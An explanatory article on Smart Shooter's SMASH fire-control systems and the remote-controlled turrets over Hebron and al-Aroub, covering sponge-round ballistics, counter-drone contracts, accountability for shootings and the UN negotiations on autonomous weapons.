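In July 2020 the company put the same technology on a remote weapon station, the 15 kg Smash Hopper, whose motors can point the gun. It fits on a tripod, a mast, a light vehicle or a medium-sized ground robot. It connects by cable or wireless link to a command network, from which it can receive targets that other sensors have found. Company sources told Lappin that safety features in the software and hardware ensure that only the operator can fire it.

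The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter develops SMASH Hopper to be mounted on armored vehicles* described a version mounted on an armoured Toyota pickup. The company said this version could hit moving targets more than 300 metres away. The next step was to be mounting it on an autonomous vehicle, which would combine Smart Shooter's aiming with self-driving like the Jaguar's.

The current model is heavier and can lock on to targets at a longer range. Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026) lists a weight of up to 25 kg and a lock-on range for ground targets of 800 metres by day and 500 metres at night. The station scans for targets automatically, and one control system can coordinate several stations. The brochure also lists two engagement modes, "Automatic & Manual", without explaining either. "Automatic" may just mean that software times the shot after the operator's command, as it does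 on the rifle sight. The brochure calls the product remote-controlled and shows a remote trigger unit, which fits that reading. Still, buyers and people living within the gun's range could reasonably want a definition.

### Hitting a walking person with a sponge round

SMASH began as a sight for rifles, whose bullets are very fast. Smart Shooter's turrets over Hebron and al-Aroub can fire sponge-tipped rounds, which are slow enough for the target to move a long way while they are in the air.

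Ignoring air resistance, a round that leaves the gun at 80 metres per second takes about 0.6 seconds to reach a target 50 metres away. A person walking across the line of fire at 1.5 metres per second covers about 0.9 metres in that time. A rifle bullet at 900 metres per second would arrive in less than 0.06 seconds, during which the same person would move about 8 centimetres.

Eighty metres per second is a realistic muzzle speed for a sponge round. Combined Systems' *40MM Sponge, Smokeless, Spin Stabilized* (2022), an American manufacturer's data sheet, gives a slightly lower speed for a 60-gram round, while Defense Technology's *40MM eXact iMpact Sponge Round* (2020) gives a considerably higher one for a 30-gram round. FAS's *40mm Sponge Grenade* (2000), which describes a US military round, gives the speed at 50 metres instead of at the muzzle. The turrets may use a different round from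 any of these.

| Round | Speed | Time to cover 50 m | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80 m/s | 0.63 s | 0.94 m |
| Combined Systems | 73–79 m/s | 0.63–0.68 s | 0.95–1.03 m |
| Defense Technology | 105 m/s | 0.48 s | 0.71 m |
| US military (FAS) | 61 m/s at 50 m | under 0.82 s | under 1.23 m |

Fifty metres is also about as far as these rounds are useful. The two manufacturers give effective ranges of 45 and 40 metres, and FAS gives a maximum of 50.

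A soldier aiming by eye would have to guess how far ahead of the walker to shoot. He would also have to aim high, because an 80-metre-per-second round drops about 1.9 metres over that distance. If he misjudged the range by five metres, the round would strike roughly 20 centimetres too high or too low. Software that measures speed and distance should do these calculations much better than he can, which is the best technical argument for putting fire control on a less-lethal weapon.

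The system's prediction holds only if the person keeps walking. If they stop just as the gun fires, the round will pass almost a metre in front of them and may hit someone else. If they bend down, a round aimed at the thigh may hit them in the face. Combined Systems warns that hits to the head, neck or chest can kill or cause serious injury. People in a crowd under fire constantly stop, duck and change direction, so a system that predicts steady movement well may be least reliable where the army has installed it.

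### What tests have shown

There seem to be no public independent figures on how often SMASH hits, with either sponge rounds or bullets. The most precise number comes from a two-day Dutch army trial against drones in Austria, held in harsh weather at ranges of up to 200 metres. Smart Shooter said that all 67 drones were hit, with up to three locked shots each, according to Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials*. That result is impressive if accurate, but it is the company's own figure, and the allowance of up to three shots per drone falls short of its slogan, "one shot, one hit".

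DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, delivered an independent analysis of counter-drone systems in April 2020, and the next month the US defence secretary agreed to cut the number of types from 28 to seven. Smart Shooter told Janes that in June the office running the selection chose SMASH as its only system for soldiers on foot to shoot down drones. This suggests that SMASH did reasonably well against its competitors, although the selection doesn't show its hit rate. Roque reported in *US DoD tests out five ‘cheap' counter-drone systems* that officials later tested the Smash Hopper against drones at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and said they were still evaluating the data.

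The British Army ordered 500 of the sights. A soldier who demonstrated one to Janes said that it released the trigger only if an optimum shot was possible. Armies do not usually buy in such numbers without trying a product first, so the orders are some evidence that the sights work, but only for shooting down drones. Unlike a person at a checkpoint, a drone over a base has no bystanders beside it, and nobody has to judge its operator's intent before shooting it down.

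### A drone-sight business

The Israeli army, too, used the sight against airborne targets early on. After mass protests began at the Gaza fence in March 2018, soldiers used it, under the name Dagger, to shoot down kites and balloons, some carrying explosives or incendiaries, according to Lappin, in *IDF rapidly developing non-lethal systems for Gaza border*.

Demand for defences against cheap attack drones has since made the company valuable. It listed on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange on 5 March 2026 at a valuation of 900 million shekels. On 29 September it announced its largest contract, with a Pentagon task force against small drones. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) reported that the shares rose more than 30 percent the next day.

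The $150 million in the headlines is the contract's maximum value. The contract makes Smart Shooter the task force's only supplier of SMASH systems for 36 months and sets terms for future orders, but it does not commit the Pentagon to spending that much, so the company cannot count the sum in its order backlog. The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* lists four firm American orders from earlier in 2026, worth about $18 million together before options. The company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 million, 27 percent more than a year before, and its loss grew from $886,000 to $4.9 million.

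These sales are mainly rifle sights for shooting at drones. None of the 2026 contracts includes crowd-control turrets. The remote station appears only in the newest contract, a $1.1 million order from an unnamed European NATO country. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract* reports that the buyer has options on further equipment, including the Smash Hopper, until the end of 2028.

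## The guns over Hebron and al-Aroub, and the arguments about them

Smart Shooter earns most of its money from drone sights, and crowd-control turrets are a small part of its business. The turrets matter much more to the people of Hebron and al-Aroub, who had no say in whether the army installed them.

### The deployment in autumn 2022

Haaretz first reported the Hebron turret in September 2022. In the article, which AURDIP republished, an army spokesman said the army was "examining the possibility" of using remote-controlled systems for approved means of crowd dispersal, and ruled out live gunfire. The army called this a pilot stage but gave reporters no end date and did not explain how it would judge the results.

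The ban on live fire comes from orders. Vice did not find the Hebron turret on Smart Shooter's website, but it did find two others that buyers could fit with an assault rifle. Nobody has reported whether the Hebron turret can hold an assault rifle. The army already fires live rounds by remote control around Gaza.

The Hebron turret was in place by 24 September 2022, when a tweet reproduced by the EurAsian Times showed video of the gun. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022) appeared two days later. Israel National News, citing Haaretz, reported that the army had installed it the week before. The Associated Press, writing on 16 November, said the turret went up "about a month ago", which would mean mid-October. Its photographer had taken pictures of the turrets at al-Aroub by 6 October, so the phrase may be left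 over from an earlier draft.

At al-Aroub, residents complain mainly about gas. They told the Associated Press that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the hillside with gas and fired without warning. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," said Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper. In September the army had said the pilot would use only sponge-tipped bullets. Either that limit applied only to Hebron or it lapsed within weeks.

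Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student who lives below the al-Aroub turrets, gave the most detailed description of them in use. *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022) quotes him as saying that a soldier who spots a small child only has to press something and the gun "fires by itself". This fits the manufacturer's account, in which a soldier commands the shot and software times it, although it sounds like a claim that the gun is autonomous. He also said the gas canisters could reach the far end of the camp.

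No public report from after mid-2023 appears to show whether the army kept the turrets, removed them or installed more. In 2022 the army declined to discuss further sites, and it has published no results from the pilot. Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) mentions Smart Shooter turrets "recently installed in Hebron and Bethlehem", but the photograph above the text shows al-Aroub, which lies between the two cities, so the text is probably not evidence of a third site. Bethlehem has had a different remote-controlled device on its separation wall, which sprays foul-smelling "skunk" water, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall*.

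### Whether better aim means less harm

Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, argues that the turrets protect both Palestinians and soldiers. She told the Associated Press that they keep soldiers at a distance from violence and that more accurate shots do less collateral damage. Soldiers can follow one person in a crowd and lock the gun on to a particular part of the body, which the army says lets them choose "less sensitive" areas and avoid bystanders. Paul Scharre, the former US Army sniper who worries about the lack of international norms, partly agrees, saying that a system with better aim and no emotions could reduce violence.

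The turret would reduce injuries from sponge rounds only if a good share of those injuries come from hits in the wrong place, the turret hits the right place more often than a soldier would, and soldiers don't fire so many more rounds that the gain disappears.

Medical research supports the idea that the harm depends on where a round hits. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar et al., 2017), a systematic review, pooled 26 studies of rubber bullets, plastic bullets and similar rounds. Of 1,984 people injured, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Strikes to the head and neck accounted for about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the disabilities. A turret that reliably kept rounds away from faces would therefore save many people's sight. Vice notes that Palestinians have lost eyes to sponge-tipped rounds.

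In the same figures, about half of the deaths did not follow a blow to the head or neck, which limits how much good aim can help. Haar and colleagues also found that injuries varied with firing distance. A turret bolted above a checkpoint cannot move back from someone who is too close, as a soldier can. The review does not give the risk per shot, because people with bruises seldom go to hospital and so are mostly missing from the studies. It also does not cover rounds fired by a computer-aided turret, for which no injury figures are public.

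Mor went further in the interview Min quotes, saying "none of the bystanders can be hit". Nobody can guarantee that with a gun that fires slow rounds at people who may stop or duck.

Tear gas is a bigger problem for the precision argument. Software may put a canister exactly where the soldier wants it, but the wind then carries the gas into houses and shops, and it affects infants and people with asthma as well as stone-throwers. Al-Muzyeen keeps the windows closed against this drifting gas, which better aim would not prevent. Abu Hishesh reported greater range and a faster rate of fire, both of which would make the problem worse. The case for precision is reasonable for sponge rounds, if soldiers use it to aim at legs, but it offers little to al-Aroub, where people mostly describe gas.

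### Who answers for a bad shot

"They always have a man in the loop making the decision," Mor told the Associated Press. This is meant to reassure people that someone can be held responsible, as with any other gun. Min reports that the army regulates the turrets like the other weapons in its arsenal. But naming a responsible person does little good unless that person could see enough, had time to think and has to answer for mistakes.

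Each turret has a lens beside the barrel, and the al-Aroub tower also carries a cluster of surveillance cameras. A zoomed image may show what is in someone's hand more clearly than a guard on a roof could see it, but it cuts out what is happening to either side. There is no public account of how much of the street an operator sees at once or whether he can hear it. Sound would help him tell a fight from a game, or notice someone shouting that they are hurt.

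The army has also not said how long operators usually take. Abu Hishesh thought the turret was "even faster than the soldiers", but an operator can aim quickly and still take time to decide whether to fire. A soldier behind concrete has less reason to hurry than one with stones landing around him. This may be the best point in the army's favour, though it depends on whether commanders tell operators to use the extra time.

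Investigations are the weakest part. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites figures from Yesh Din, an Israeli rights group, showing that fewer than one percent of complaints that Israeli forces had harmed Palestinians between 2017 and 2021 led to an indictment. Courts convicted three soldiers of killing Palestinians in that period, and all three received short sentences of military community service. The figures cover every kind of complaint, including some that were no doubt mistaken or impossible to prove. None is known to concern a turret, but a complaint about one would go through the same system.

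A turret might make shootings easier to investigate, because its camera feed could show what the operator saw before he fired. That would be better evidence than exists for most shootings by soldiers with rifles. The army has not said whether it keeps the recordings or would share them with anyone outside the army. Without them, a person hit by a sponge round is probably worse off than before, because witnesses cannot see a soldier to describe.

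Software also makes it harder to assign responsibility for an injury. Suppose an operator selects a man throwing stones, the man ducks and the round blinds the woman behind him. The operator chose a permitted target, the commander approved the weapon, and the company can point out that a soldier gave the order. Issa Amro, the Hebron activist, complained to Haaretz that Israel's military technology industry "is not accountable for anything it does". He also feared that someone might hack the gun. An army can make the operator's commander answerable for the result, whatever caused it, but nothing published shows that the Israeli army has done so.

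### Whether distance makes force easier

Omar Shakir, then Israel and Palestine director at Human Rights Watch, described the turrets as part of a "slide toward the digital dehumanization of weapons systems". He told Min that such technology removes some of the human judgment that policing requires. To fire on a crowd, a soldier normally has to stand within range of the stones and look at the people he is about to hurt. The worry behind the phrase is that if he can fire from a chair, he may do it sooner and for less reason.

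The army replies that remote fire makes soldiers safer and easier to supervise. An officer can stand behind an operator and watch the same screen, which is hard to do with a patrol spread along an alley. The turret also removes fear as an excuse for shooting. A soldier who thinks a firebomb is about to hit him may fire at the first movement.

Putting soldiers on the street has not guaranteed restraint. Human Rights Watch investigated eight deaths in the West Bank between July 2022 and October 2023 and concluded that Israeli forces had killed all eight people unlawfully. In Jenin, soldiers apparently in a café overlooking the street shot Sidqi Zakarneh as he crawled away wounded. Soldiers can kill this way without a remote-controlled gun, and Shakir's argument would be weaker if it implied that being close to people makes soldiers humane.

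But the two sides are describing different kinds of shots. Remote operation could reduce panicked fire during a serious clash and also increase casual fire from the same tower on a quiet evening. Only the army has the figures needed to tell which effect is larger.

A useful test would count the rounds and gas canisters fired per clash at al-Aroub before and after the turrets arrived, and compare the counts with those from a similar camp without turrets. It would also record injuries, including those to bystanders, and how often soldiers gave a warning. To test the claim about supervision, researchers would have to check how often an officer was watching, and how often one stopped a shot or disciplined an operator afterwards.

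Comparing the amount of gas fired over al-Aroub before and after the guns were installed would mislead, because the army was stepping up its raids throughout the West Bank in 2022. An increase might reflect more raids rather than easier shooting. UN figures cited by Human Rights Watch show a further rise in operations, from an average of 340 a month in the first nine months of 2023 to 640 in the months after 7 October. The residents' accounts of near-nightly gas and no warnings favour Shakir's side, but they don't establish whether easier shooting or more raids was the cause.

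### Testing weapons on Palestinians

Amro objects to the gun regardless of how well it works. "We are not a training and simulation for Israeli companies," he told the Associated Press. In a MintPress News article republished by ZNetwork, he said the army tries out new equipment on Palestinians and "then they sell it to other countries". He also said the checkpoint didn't need a gun because it already had plenty of fences, doors and gates, and there was no violence there. Haaretz, however, described the spot as a focal point of past clashes.

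The army has conceded part of this by calling the deployment a pilot and saying it was testing the system. The Palestinians under the gun had not agreed to take part. Police forces everywhere try out equipment on the public, but Palestinians in Hebron cannot vote for or against the government that runs the trial, and they have no practical way to stop it. The UN principles on policing call for testing, so a trial is not wrong in itself. But an evaluation that nobody outside the army can read gives little protection to the people it is meant to protect.

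No document has come to light showing that the army chose Hebron to help Smart Shooter win customers. The army's stated purpose was to prepare better for people "disrupting order". The company already had contracts with dozens of militaries by 2022, according to the Associated Press. It also left the Hebron turret off its website, which would be odd if it wanted to use the deployment as advertising. Its biggest deal since then, reported by The Jerusalem Post, is for sights used to shoot down drones.

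None of this disproves Amro's claim, because a company can learn from a trial without advertising it, and may mention it to buyers in private. Proof would be something like a sales presentation that cites Hebron, or an agreement giving Smart Shooter the army's footage and firing data. Without such evidence, the export motive is plausible but unproven. But Palestinians were test subjects by the army's own account, and that is enough to support most of his complaint.

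### Policing law and the 2018 ruling

The policing standards that bind soldiers dispersing a West Bank crowd apply to sponge rounds and gas as well as to bullets. Force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat. A single sponge round at the leg of someone about to throw a firebomb could meet that standard. Firing gas across a whole camp in response to a few dozen young men at one end is much harder to justify.

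Human Rights Watch points out that Israel does not publish its army's rules on the use of force, so outsiders cannot check what the army tells turret operators. Some details have leaked, though, and Haaretz reported that since December 2021 soldiers have been allowed to shoot at fleeing Palestinians who had earlier thrown stones or firebombs. If the army ever loaded a turret with live bullets, a rule like that would matter more than the turret's software.

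In spring 2018, Israeli soldiers shot large numbers of protesters at the Gaza fence. Several rights groups, including Yesh Din and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, asked Israel's High Court to forbid live fire at people who posed no immediate danger to life. The state answered that Hamas was behind the protests, that they were part of its armed conflict with Israel, and that soldiers used live rounds only as a last resort. On 24 May 2018, in *Yesh Din v. Chief of Staff*, three judges unanimously rejected the petitions. They accepted the army's rules as lawful and left particular shootings to the army's own inquiries.

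The judgment suggests how an Israeli court might treat the turrets, though it does not settle anything about Hebron, where the setting is different and the army excludes live rounds. Judges could well approve the written rules and leave a disputed shot to military investigators, whose record is the underlying problem.

### Why the UN talks may miss these guns

Campaigners have cited the turrets in calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch did so in 2023 and noted that Palestine was among the states supporting one. But the treaty under discussion might well not restrict the turrets.

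States have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms in war. The draft definition in the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covers a weapon that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". At Hebron and al-Aroub, a soldier picks the person and commands the shot, so the turrets fall outside the definition. The Gaza towers do too, as long as a soldier fires them.

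A United Nations transcript from the group's 2026 meetings distinguishes between targets that personnel have picked themselves and a class of targets from which the system selects whom to engage. A soldier who locks the gun on to one stone-thrower has picked the target. If the soldier instead set the gun to fire at anyone who raised an arm, the machine would select whom to shoot, and the definition would no longer exclude the gun on the ground that a soldier had picked the target.

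Israel has worked to keep the rules narrow. It voted against a 2025 UN resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence, along with the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision there even when a large majority supports it.

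The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a campaigner's account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the prohibitions were gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

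The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the outcome a significant step forward, in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That description is generous, because states agreed to draft something but the talks need not end in a binding treaty. The talks will run until 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*.

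Even a binding treaty might not cover a crowd-control turret that chose its own targets. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate at the 2026 expert meetings welcomed the addition of the words "with lethal force" to the definition. The 2025 draft had specified that a lethal weapon still counts if someone uses it only to injure. Governments could argue for years over whether a gun loaded with sponge rounds is a lethal weapon, although such rounds have killed people.
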